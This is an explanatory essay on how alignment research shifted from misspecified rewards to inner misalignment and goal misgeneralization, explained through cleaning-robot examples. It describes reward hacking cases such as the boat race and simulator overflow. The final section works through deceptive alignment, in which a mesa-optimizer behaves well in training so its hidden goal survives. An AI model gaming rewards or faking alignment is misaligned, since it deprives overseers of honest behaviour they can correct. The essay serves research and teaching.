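# From misspecified rewards to inner misalignment: how AI alignment concern shifted, 2019 to 2022

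## What is the difference between a wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a way to score its behaviour, rather than writing that behaviour rule by rule. An automatic procedure then adjusts the system in many small steps until it scores highly. This can go wrong in two ways. The score may reward the wrong behaviour, or the score may be right but the system may learn a habit that scores well in training and produces unintended behaviour afterwards. Between 2019 and 2022, much of the field's concern shifted from the first problem to the second.

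### How training works

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values, called parameters. In supervised learning, developers give the network examples with the right answers, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats.

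Reinforcement learning does without right answers. An agent (a robot, say, or a program playing a game) acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that depends on what it did and what happened next. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: for every situation, the policy fixes how likely each possible action is. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the total reward the agent collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. For a policy π,

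V(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. "Training objective" is the general name for whatever training pushes up or down, whether a reward or a loss.

Reward affects an agent by changing its parameters during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that once training stops, the agent follows whatever policy its parameters encode, and its actions no longer depend on the training objective. For example, a robot that was rewarded for cleaning during training does not consult the reward function when it acts afterward.

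Generalization is how well a policy does in situations that training never covered. It becomes harder under distribution shift, when the situations met in use differ from those met in training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers. Some shift is unavoidable. Evan Hubinger observed on the podcast AXRP that even the advancing date makes the world differ from the training data.

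### Outer and inner alignment

So there are three things that can come apart: what the designers want, what the training objective rewards, and what the trained system pursues when it acts. Hubinger and colleagues supplied the standard names for the gaps between them. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the designers want. Inner alignment is the match between the goal a trained model pursues and the training objective. (They stated the inner problem for mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for actions that serve some objective; other writers apply the term more widely.)

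Outer alignment fails through reward misspecification, where the reward or feedback used in training favours behaviour that the designers do not want. The typical result is specification gaming, which is behaviour that scores well on a flawed objective while defeating its purpose. When the flawed objective is a reward, researchers also call this reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it.

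Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, explains why sensible-looking objectives go wrong in this way. A measure that stands in for a goal stops tracking the goal once it is optimized hard. Amodei and colleagues imagined a designer who rewards a cleaning robot for using bleach, having noticed that its success in an office is normally proportional to the bleach it uses. But a robot trained hard on that measure may pour the bleach down the drain.

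Goal misgeneralization is the most important inner alignment failure here. It occurs when a model receives correct feedback in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game where the only reward came from reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and skilfully dodged obstacles to reach the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour. They say an agent has a goal when it acts capably and appears to optimize a particular reward, whether or not it has anything like a wish.

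The field still uses both ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains misalignment in terms of "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation".

### Three cleaning robots

Amodei and colleagues used a fictional office-cleaning robot as an example throughout their paper, and extending that example helps separate the failures. Suppose three teams each build a robot to remove dirt from floors.

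Team one rewards its robot whenever the robot's camera picture shows no dirt. This is close to the original example, in which a robot rewarded for not seeing messes closes its eyes. Suppose a session lasts 60 minutes, each minute with a dirt-free picture earns one point, and cleaning takes 40 minutes. A robot that cleans collects about 20 points, while one that spends a minute pulling a cloth over its lens collects 59. Training favours behaviour that scores higher, so if the robot ever happens to cover its lens, it will learn to keep doing so. The camera robot does what its reward favours, in the training rooms and everywhere else, so the fault lies in the reward and not in the learning.

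Team two is more careful. Inspectors measure the dirt on the floor before and after each session, and the robot earns reward for the dirt it removes. In every training room, the dirt is by the windows. The robot becomes excellent at its job, and a customer takes it home to a house where the dirt is by the kitchen door. It steers neatly around the furniture, but it goes to the living-room window and brushes a clean patch of floor. The reward was right, because inspectors in this house would award nothing for that. But training produced the policy "go to the windows and brush", which had earned the same reward as "find the dirt and remove it" in every room the robot had seen. Hubinger and colleagues gave a simpler example of the same problem, in which an agent earns reward for reaching doors and all the doors in training are red. Nobody can tell whether the agent has learned to reach doors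 or to reach red things until a blue door appears.

Team three uses the same inspectors and the same correct reward. Its robot also works well in the training rooms, but its sensors misread the dark carpets and mirrored wardrobes in the new house, so it drives into the walls and fails to do anything sensible. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization, to distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which the robot would efficiently clean the wrong place.

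The window robot and the wall-hitting robot both worked in the showroom, and both leave the floor at home dirty. The distinction between them matters because more competence, the usual remedy for poor generalization, has opposite effects on the two failures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* illustrates this with an agent that plans using two learned models, one to predict what its actions will do and another to judge which outcomes are good. Better predictions help an agent that was blundering, but if its judgement of outcomes is biased, they only make it plan more competently towards the wrong outcome, just as a better map would get the window robot to the wrong place sooner. Langosco and colleagues conclude that incompetence can cause accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. This hardly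 matters with a vacuum cleaner, and the worry is about much more capable systems.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two goal failures can occur together, when designers specify the goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from that specification.

### What repairs each failure

The camera robot is easier to fix, at least in principle, because more accurate feedback acts directly on the fault. Team one can replace the camera score with team two's inspectors. A covered lens then earns nothing and a clean floor earns a lot, so further training in the same rooms moves the policy towards cleaning. The new measure may have a loophole of its own, as the bleach measure did.

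More accurate feedback would not help the window robot, because the inspectors already measure the dirt perfectly. Even if team two sent ten inspectors with finer scales, "go to the windows and brush" would still earn exactly as much in each training room as "find the dirt and remove it." Training compares policies only by their rewards, so it has no basis for preferring one of two policies that earn the same. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a training situation as "non-distinguishing" for a true goal (remove dirt) and a proxy goal (brush by the windows) if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such a situation can never produce a training signal against pursuing the proxy, however exact the reward.

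When the intended goal and a proxy fit the training data equally well, which one the network learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training procedure, meaning their built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. The network can learn the intended goal, but Langosco and colleagues give reasons to expect that it often will not. A proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal does, or may offer more frequent reward along the way. For example, a window is a large bright rectangle, which is much easier to pick out than a thin film of dust on a patterned floor. If a network can get full reward by relying on the window, training does little to make it learn about dust.

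The obvious fix is to change the training rooms. If team two puts dirt under tables and behind doors, the window policy loses reward in those rooms, and training can then steer the robot away from it. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the learned goal. But the training environments have to vary in the right way. The game's levels already had different layouts, which did not help while the coin stayed at the end. Similarly, training the window robot in a thousand rooms with different wallpaper and furniture would not change its policy if all the dirt were still by the windows.

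Training also needs enough rooms where the dirt lies away from the windows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result that shows how a few such rooms can fail to be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the dirt lies away from the windows in a share α of the training rooms. A policy that always heads for the windows loses nothing in the other rooms and at most 1 in these, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training never finds the exact optimum; it stops within some margin ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the window policy counts as good enough, and training may stop there.

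Suppose one training room in a hundred is odd (α = 0.01) and training stops within 0.02 of the best return. The window policy passes because it loses only about a hundredth of the score. If the robot is then used in houses where 90% of rooms have their dirt elsewhere, and heading for the window loses more than 0.8 of the attainable return in each such room, its average shortfall is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass, not how likely training is to produce it.

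Their proposed remedy is to replace random sampling with an adversary that picks the rooms where the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return. As long as the robot ignores dirt, those will be rooms with dirt away from the windows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that developers must be able to train in these odd rooms, which requires building or simulating them. They also acknowledge that the reward must be reliable there, so the remedy can fix the window robot only if developers have already avoided the mistake that produced the camera robot.

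Even if the window robot notices that it is earning nothing in the new house, noticing is not enough to correct it if nothing changes its parameters. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned in training to follow an expert that did so. When they swapped in an "anti-expert" that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it, although it could observe that its reward was now negative. Developers could keep training the robot after release, and a few afternoons without reward would then correct it. Hubinger argues on AXRP that the system would still meet each new situation with a policy formed by everything earlier, before any correction for that situation. He is concerned about actions so bad that no later correction can undo them.

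### The shift and its two proposed causes

Around 2016, most technical writing on alignment was about problems like the camera robot's, in which designers give a powerful system the wrong objective and it pursues that objective too well. By the end of 2022, much of the writing was about problems like the window robot's, in which a system is trained on a good objective but learns to pursue something else.

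Two developments in between could explain the change. The first is the apparent success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training uses its predictions as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues had explained the appeal in 2020, noting that judging whether a result is good is often easier than specifying a good result in advance. They also warned that a system can game an inaccurate reward model. If researchers still came to believe that human feedback had made goals much easier to specify, they would have worried less about misspecified rewards, and the learned goal would have been the remaining problem. The second development is the 2019 theory of learned optimization from Hubinger and colleagues, which argued that even a perfect objective may leave a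 model's own goal undetermined. It also described deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal behaves well in training so that training will not change that goal. On this explanation, concern about learned goals would have grown even if rewards had seemed no easier to specify.

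## What failures did alignment researchers expect in 2016 to 2018?

The best-known account of a powerful system pursuing the wrong objective came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). Burden et al. (2023) retell it in their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. A machine far more intelligent than people is tasked with making as many paperclips as possible. It calculates that it would make more by converting the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Its overseers would reduce the number of paperclips if they interfered, so it prevents them from doing so.

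Asking for only one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown would not fix the problem, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has made a million. Every recount makes it slightly more certain, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome, in which a system achieves the stated task in an unexpected and bad way, perverse instantiation.

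The paperclip story is a threat model, an account of how AI development could lead to catastrophe. It depends on a flawed goal, a system that optimizes that goal very hard, and instrumental convergence, Bostrom's term for the idea that resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Burden et al. question whether a superintelligent system would have to optimize so hard, since people are intelligent without obviously maximizing anything.

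### Five concrete problems

Amodei and colleagues wanted to discuss the same kind of failure without bringing in superintelligence, because they thought doing so could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* focuses on accidents, where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper describes five research problems and sorts them by where the design process goes wrong.

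Two of the five problems come from a wrong objective. Negative side effects occur when the reward covers one part of the environment and ignores the rest, so a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. The other problem is reward hacking, as in the camera robot example. In both cases the objective would lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

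Scalable oversight, the problem of giving good feedback on work that takes a long time to judge, is a mixed case. A user who spent a few hours inspecting an office could accurately judge how well the robot had cleaned it, but nobody can do that for every training example. Training has to rely on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which makes side effects and reward hacking more likely.

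The remaining two problems, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift, arise even when the objective is correct. Safe exploration means learning without disastrous experiments, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Researchers had therefore already written in 2016 that a system with a correct objective could still behave badly.

Amodei and colleagues, however, expected distribution shift mainly to make a system's beliefs about the world wrong. They said these failures would disappear if the system had perfect beliefs. An agent running a power grid might confidently and wrongly perceive that a region was short of electricity, and overload the grid by sending more. An office robot that had never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap. They therefore wanted systems that detect when they are performing badly, so that they can ask a person or act cautiously.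 This would help the wall-hitting robot from the previous section much more than the window robot, which could see the kitchen correctly and still head for the window.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) also listed both misspecified reward functions and distributional shifts among the reasons people considered reinforcement learning unsafe.

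Still, many researchers thought reward hacking was the deeper problem because it had so many possible sources. A robot's sensors show it only part of the office. Complicated software has bugs, and a learned reward can give absurdly high scores to strange inputs. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them even more popular, until clicks no longer indicate which adverts are useful. A physical device has to compute the reward, so an agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with the device. Amodei and colleagues concluded that bad objectives have general causes, and that telling each designer to be more careful would not be enough.

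### The boat race and the list of hacks

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published what became the standard example of a misspecified reward. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

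Krakovna and her co-authors at DeepMind (2020) later explained that the targets were a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that an agent gains points for progress and loses the same points for undoing it. If the boat had earned a point for each metre towards the finish and lost a point for each metre back, driving in a full circle would have earned it nothing.

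OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race, or having people evaluate its attempts. Even a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. OpenAI also warned that a neural network used to supply the reward could have regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, combined several scattered lists of cases like this into one. She included only clear hacks and left out behaviour that was merely poor. In one case from 1998, an evolutionary algorithm (a program that varies and selects candidate solutions over many generations) had to find a way to land aircraft. It produced a solution that used a force large enough to overflow the simulator's arithmetic. The simulator then recorded the force as zero, and the solution received a perfect score.

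A reader's comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI* described an agent that trained inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed. Amodei and colleagues had cited a case in physical hardware, where an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time instead became a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer.

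The boat exploited a badly chosen score, the aircraft program exploited a software bug, and the circuit used a feature of the room that nobody had considered part of the problem. So a designer could choose a sensible score and still leave a loophole elsewhere.

### Four ways a measure stops working

Goodhart's law covers many of these failures but does not explain why a measure fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms. They considered someone who has a true goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and so selects options with high values of M.

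**Regressional Goodhart** comes from measurement error. Suppose M = G + X, where the true value G and the error X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An option measures 3. It may be very good or very lucky, and is probably some of each. Because G and X have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to account for the high score, so on average each supplies half of it:

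E[G | M = 3] = 3 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.5

For normal variables with mean 0, the expected true value is the measurement multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)), where G is the true value and X is the error. If G had variance 1 and X had variance 3, an option measuring 3 would have an expected true value of only 0.75.

This is disappointing but fairly harmless. An option that measures 4 has an expected value of only 2, but picking the highest measurement is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls this the easiest variant to beat, since a calculation like the one above corrects for it.

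Whether this is harmless depends on how the errors are distributed, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) showed that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, a very high score mostly reflects a very large error, and among the top scores, a higher score can mean a lower true value.

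**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when strong selection leads to cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than measurement error, because the change can be sudden. The boat race fits this variant, because hitting targets went along with racing in ordinary play but not in the extreme case of the lagoon.

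**Causal Goodhart** occurs when somebody changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the students anything. The robot that pours bleach down the drain similarly uses more bleach without cleaning anything.

**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another agent with its own goals. The paper mentions a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. It argues that all these effects matter more for AI because their importance depends on the amount of optimization applied to the proxy.

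### Remedies for a bad objective

Designers who cannot list everything they care about could instead penalize a robot for changing things unnecessarily. This would protect the vase even if nobody mentioned vases. But "change" is hard to define. Amodei and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. A robot trained on that penalty would also have a reason to stop people from changing the room, perhaps by putting a chair back whenever its owner moved it.

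A better version compares the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing. The owner would have moved the chair anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for that. But doing nothing can cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the designers represent the room, because a spinning fan can count as an unchanging object or as one that changes constantly.

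Another proposal was to penalize an agent's influence over its surroundings. One mathematical measure of influence is how precisely the agent can control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of influence, because the agent can either press it or not. A penalty on influence could even encourage the robot to break the vase, because doing so removes the option of breaking it later.

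Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Suppose the designer tested a cleaning robot's reward only in rooms without vases. A reward that ignores vases would have worked equally well in those rooms whether or not she cared about vases, so her choice of that reward doesn't show whether she did. A robot using this method would therefore be uncertain whether vases matter, and if it planned cautiously, it would go around them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) judges that the method avoids side effects "to some degree".

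Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning goes further by not requiring designers to write a reward. A person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to learn them from the person's behavior. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives an example in which a robot believes a mother wants it to take her children to the park. When she barricades the door and screams at it not to, it revises its belief and stays home.

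The approach also gave a robot a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose a robot thinks there is an 80% chance that an action is worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Because the robot is unsure whether the action is good, it does better by waiting and letting the owner stop it if the action is bad, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

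The same arithmetic explains an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligent machines. A robot that becomes certain the action is worth 10 expects 10 whether it waits or not, so it no longer has a reason to leave the decision to its owner. If its method of learning her preferences was faulty, that certainty may be mistaken. MIRI also doubted that anyone knew how to build such a system.

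These remedies were meant to improve the objective, on the assumption that a system would pursue a good objective once designers had one or had a good way to infer one. A few writers had begun to discuss learned systems that optimize for goals of their own, but the remedies included no way to prevent that.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, divided safety problems into specification and robustness, which helps to show where a wrongly learned goal would have belonged. The paper introduced a set of small test environments, including ones for side effects, reward gaming and distributional shift. Each has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores the behaviour the designers actually want. An environment tests specification if the visible reward differs from this hidden score, and robustness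 if the two agree and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

In 2018 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind added a third category, assurance, which means making sure people can understand and monitor a system while it operates. The other two were specification, which means making a system's behaviour match its designers' intentions, and robustness, which means keeping the system within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three categories.

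The window robot has a robustness problem by the gridworlds test, because its reward was correct. The robot that drove into walls falls in the same category, although only the window robot was competent. With assurance, the people monitoring either robot might have caught the failure, if they could tell what the robot was heading for.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

*The Value Learning Problem*, by Nate Soares of MIRI, came closer to separating a system's knowledge from its goals. MIRI released it in 2015 and a revised version in May 2016. Soares wrote that a superintelligent machine would act "as programmed", and that a formal specification could match people's intentions poorly. He argued that even for a simple task, the system would have to learn in detail what people value and also "be motivated by this knowledge".

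A system could meet the first requirement and fail the second. The paperclip machine might predict perfectly that people would object to its plan and carry it out anyway, because their objections have no weight in its objective. MIRI's fear therefore did not depend on machines being too literal-minded to understand a request. Researchers later disagreed about what else these texts had predicted.

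Soares discussed teaching a system what to value from labelled examples and listed open problems for that approach. The worries about wrong objectives and wrong learning overlap here, because labelled examples can be as ambiguous as the window robot's training rooms.

### Were the toy cases the danger itself?

OpenAI called a boat going in circles "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but presented the behaviour as a sign of the more general problem that designers often use imperfect measures because they cannot capture exactly what they want. One reader of *Specification gaming examples in AI* valued such cases as a "proof of concept" when explaining safety problems. Bostrom also used paperclips as an illustration, but of a catastrophe that he took seriously.

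Amodei and colleagues were more cautious about scale. They acknowledged that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that developers could correct it without much harm. They expected it to worsen as agents became more capable and acted over longer periods, and they found the risk of larger accidents hard to gauge. They still presented the underlying problems as real for industrial control systems and medical software, and they proposed experiments that researchers could run then. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real-world cases and focused on aspects of those cases that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

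The toy cases are strong evidence that optimization finds loopholes designers miss, but much weaker evidence for catastrophe. Catastrophe also requires a system powerful enough to do great damage before anyone can correct it. In the boat race, the researchers could watch the agent and immediately see what had gone wrong. A list of known hacks includes only those that somebody noticed, so it is not evidence of how often a more capable system would find one that nobody noticed.

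## What did the 2019 theory of learned optimization add?

Some writers had already worried about learned systems with goals of their own, which they called "optimization daemons". In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues turned this loose idea into a theory. They defined such a system, described when training might produce one, and argued that it could behave well in training for the wrong reasons.

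### Daemons and Christiano's benchmark

*Optimization daemons*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained alignment ideas, describes how something under strong optimization can become an optimizer itself. Its main example is natural selection, which shaped DNA for reproduction and in one case produced brains that make plans. At first the brains' goals led to reproduction, but later they no longer did so reliably.

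The entry listed several conditions that it said would each be enough to keep daemons out of an AI system. One was that the optimization was too weak to create a daemon, which seemed true of every system that existed then. Another was that the advanced AI doing the optimizing could create only systems that shared all its goals and safety properties. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* says the entry probably dates from 2016. It also credits Wei Dai with raising a similar idea on the SL4 mailing list, and mentions two posts about daemons that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI.

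In March 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, reached a similar worry by sketching a powerful system that developers might build from roughly known methods. He used it as the standard that a safe system would have to match. One network predicts what the system will observe, and another learns from people's scores which sequences of actions and observations look good. A policy network and a network that estimates long-run value then guide a search for the actions that people would score highest.

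Christiano expected this system to fail in two ways. The first was the familiar problem of a wrong objective. People would be scoring what appeared on their screens, so a strong search would find ways to make the screens look good, perhaps by corrupting the sensors. The second was that the policy and value networks could encode wrong goals of their own, since many networks with wrong goals would have performed equally well on everything seen so far. Further training would reward a better understanding of what people want, so he expected a model with somewhat wrong goals and a separate, instrumental reason to appear helpful.

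### An optimizer that produces another optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the word "daemon", which came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the systems sound too much like people. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible plans, policies or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system fits this definition. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the cap's designer who compared ways of doing so.

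Training fits the definition, because it searches through possible parameter settings for ones that score well. The paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer and its training objective the base objective. The resulting network is usually not an optimizer itself. A network that labels photographs, for example, generally just turns a picture into a label. But a network could also learn to predict the results of several plans and choose the one that does best by some standard. In that case the network is a mesa-optimizer, and its standard is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", since the new optimizer sits one level below the training procedure.

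The paper summarizes the relationship in two lines, assuming that the network finds the best policy for its own objective:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

The first line describes training, which selects the parameters θ whose policy scores best on the base objective. The second line describes the network, which follows the policy π that scores best on the mesa-objective fixed by its parameters. The mesa-objective affects training only through the behaviour it produces.

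Suppose that in the training environment pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the network is rewarded when the lamp is on. A network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. A person reading the logs could tell that the lamp earns the reward, because the reward arrives ten seconds after the press. But training selects networks by their output, which is the same for both.

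The paper's main analogy is evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms that spread their genes. Plants carry out responses that selection has tuned, but people also make their own plans to get food, company and comfort, which correlated with reproduction in the ancestral environment. Someone who decides not to have children may pursue human goals very competently but do badly by evolution's standard.

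Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Evolution specifies a brain indirectly through DNA, which favours compact designs, and they think compactness may favour planning, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, sets the parameters directly. On AXRP, Hubinger warned that it is easy to go astray by thinking too much about humans. He still found the example useful because evolution is the only known training process to have produced a highly intelligent system.

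### When would training produce a mesa-optimizer?

A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few simple rules, so training need not produce one that searches. Chess has far too many positions for this approach, because rules fixed in advance have to cover every position that might arise, while a search can deal with the one on the board. When the paper appeared, the best chess programs used learned judgements to guide a search procedure that their designers had written.

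The paper expresses this as a toy model. It measures optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of options that remain. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each needing a completely different policy, and training can apply P bits in total. Producing a network that can do x bits of search in any situation uses up f(x) of them. The rest go into tuning the network's responses in advance, and have to be spread across all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

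(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. The last term isn't divided by N because the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in.

For example, let P = 100 and f(x) = x². With two situations, the best choice is one bit of search, which gives 99/2 + 1 = 50.5 bits per situation, barely more than the 50 from tuning alone. With twenty situations, the best choice is ten bits of search, which uses the whole budget and gives 10 bits per situation, compared with 5 from tuning alone. In this model, search therefore becomes more useful as the number of situations grows. But the model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which is rarely true of real tasks, and the paper describes many of its simplifications as questionable.

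Search may also be more compact than a memorized solution. Writing down every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, while a general method for finding a path takes fairly little. If training strongly favours compact solutions, it might produce a network that can solve any maze even though it trained on only one. Predicting people could have a similar effect, because people plan, and a network that can model their planning might reuse the same machinery to do its own planning. The paper extends this argument to tasks with human-produced training data, even if the tasks aren't about people.

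Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it can reach a mesa-optimizer only if performance mostly improves along the way. A partly built search procedure may not improve performance, in which case training might never complete it. Larger networks and networks that can store intermediate results are more likely to become mesa-optimizers.

A penalty on running time should make learned search less likely. Hubinger explained the trade-off between size and speed on AXRP by comparing search with a lookup table, which lists the right action for every case. The table is enormous but quick to consult, while search is compact but slow to run. Designers could also reduce the advantage of learned search by building in a search procedure themselves, or by training many narrow systems instead of one general one.

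The 2019 theory does not establish how often training produces mesa-optimizers. When asked about this on the AXRP podcast in 2021, Hubinger replied, "I have no idea", and guessed that most trained systems were not mesa-optimizers. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, behaved as if it was trying to win, but he suspected that it was mostly a collection of heuristics. He also said that he had no strong results showing that search is simple in the sense that matters for training a neural network.

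### How a wrong goal can pass training

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They describe three ways this can happen.

In proxy alignment, the network pursues a goal that correlates with the base objective during training. For example, a robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible does well until it finds a way to scatter the dust again, and then it sweeps the same floor over and over. Another robot's goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. The floor is the easiest source of dust during training, but in a customer's house the robot may find that the soil in a potted plant is a better source.

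In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly. Suppose inspectors grade 500 kinds of stain differently, but the robot's network has room for only 20 categories. Even the best possible training would give the robot only a rough copy of the inspectors' standard. Its mistakes may not matter until it encounters stains that were rare in training.

Suboptimality alignment means that a model with a wrong objective behaves well because it makes mistakes. The paper's example is a robot whose goal is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans. If it learns that the dirt just ends up somewhere else, it will stop cleaning.

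Proxies can be attractive because they take less computation to pursue. The paper considers a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less reasoning. Similarly, a network that pursues a proxy doesn't need to keep computing why the proxy matters.

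A proxy may also be easier to learn first. To pursue a proxy, a network has to learn how its actions affect it. To pursue the base objective, the network may also have to learn how the proxy affects that objective. The paper therefore suggests that networks might begin with proxies and become better aligned with more training. But a capable network might work out what its training rewards while its own objective is still different.

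### The argument for deceptive alignment

The paper uses a robot on a three-by-three grid to illustrate what could happen next. The base objective is to reach corner A quickly, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many of its five runs as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training permanently changes its objective to reaching A.

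A robot that goes to B immediately will reach it only once, but one that goes to A twice and then to B in the remaining runs will reach B three times. A robot that knows these rules and plans across all five runs will therefore act as if it has the right goal until training ends.

Uncertainty about when training ends doesn't entirely remove the incentive. Suppose the robot can't tell which run it is in and chooses B with a probability of 0.6 each time. It has a 0.6 chance of choosing B in the first run and a 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 chance of first choosing it in the second. In either case it gets one visit. It has a 0.16 chance of getting through both training runs unchanged, and can then expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 visits over the three remaining runs. It therefore averages 0.6 + 0.24 + 0.16 × 1.8 ≈ 1.13 visits, slightly more than the single visit it would get by always choosing B.

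The grid example assumes that the robot searches for ways to achieve an objective. A real network may have no objective. It could instead learn thousands of useful heuristics, none of which represents a goal, and it would then have no goal to protect from modification. Hubinger and colleagues had no confirmed case of a dangerous mesa-optimizer to answer this objection. They also assumed that a system that searches would have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for one.

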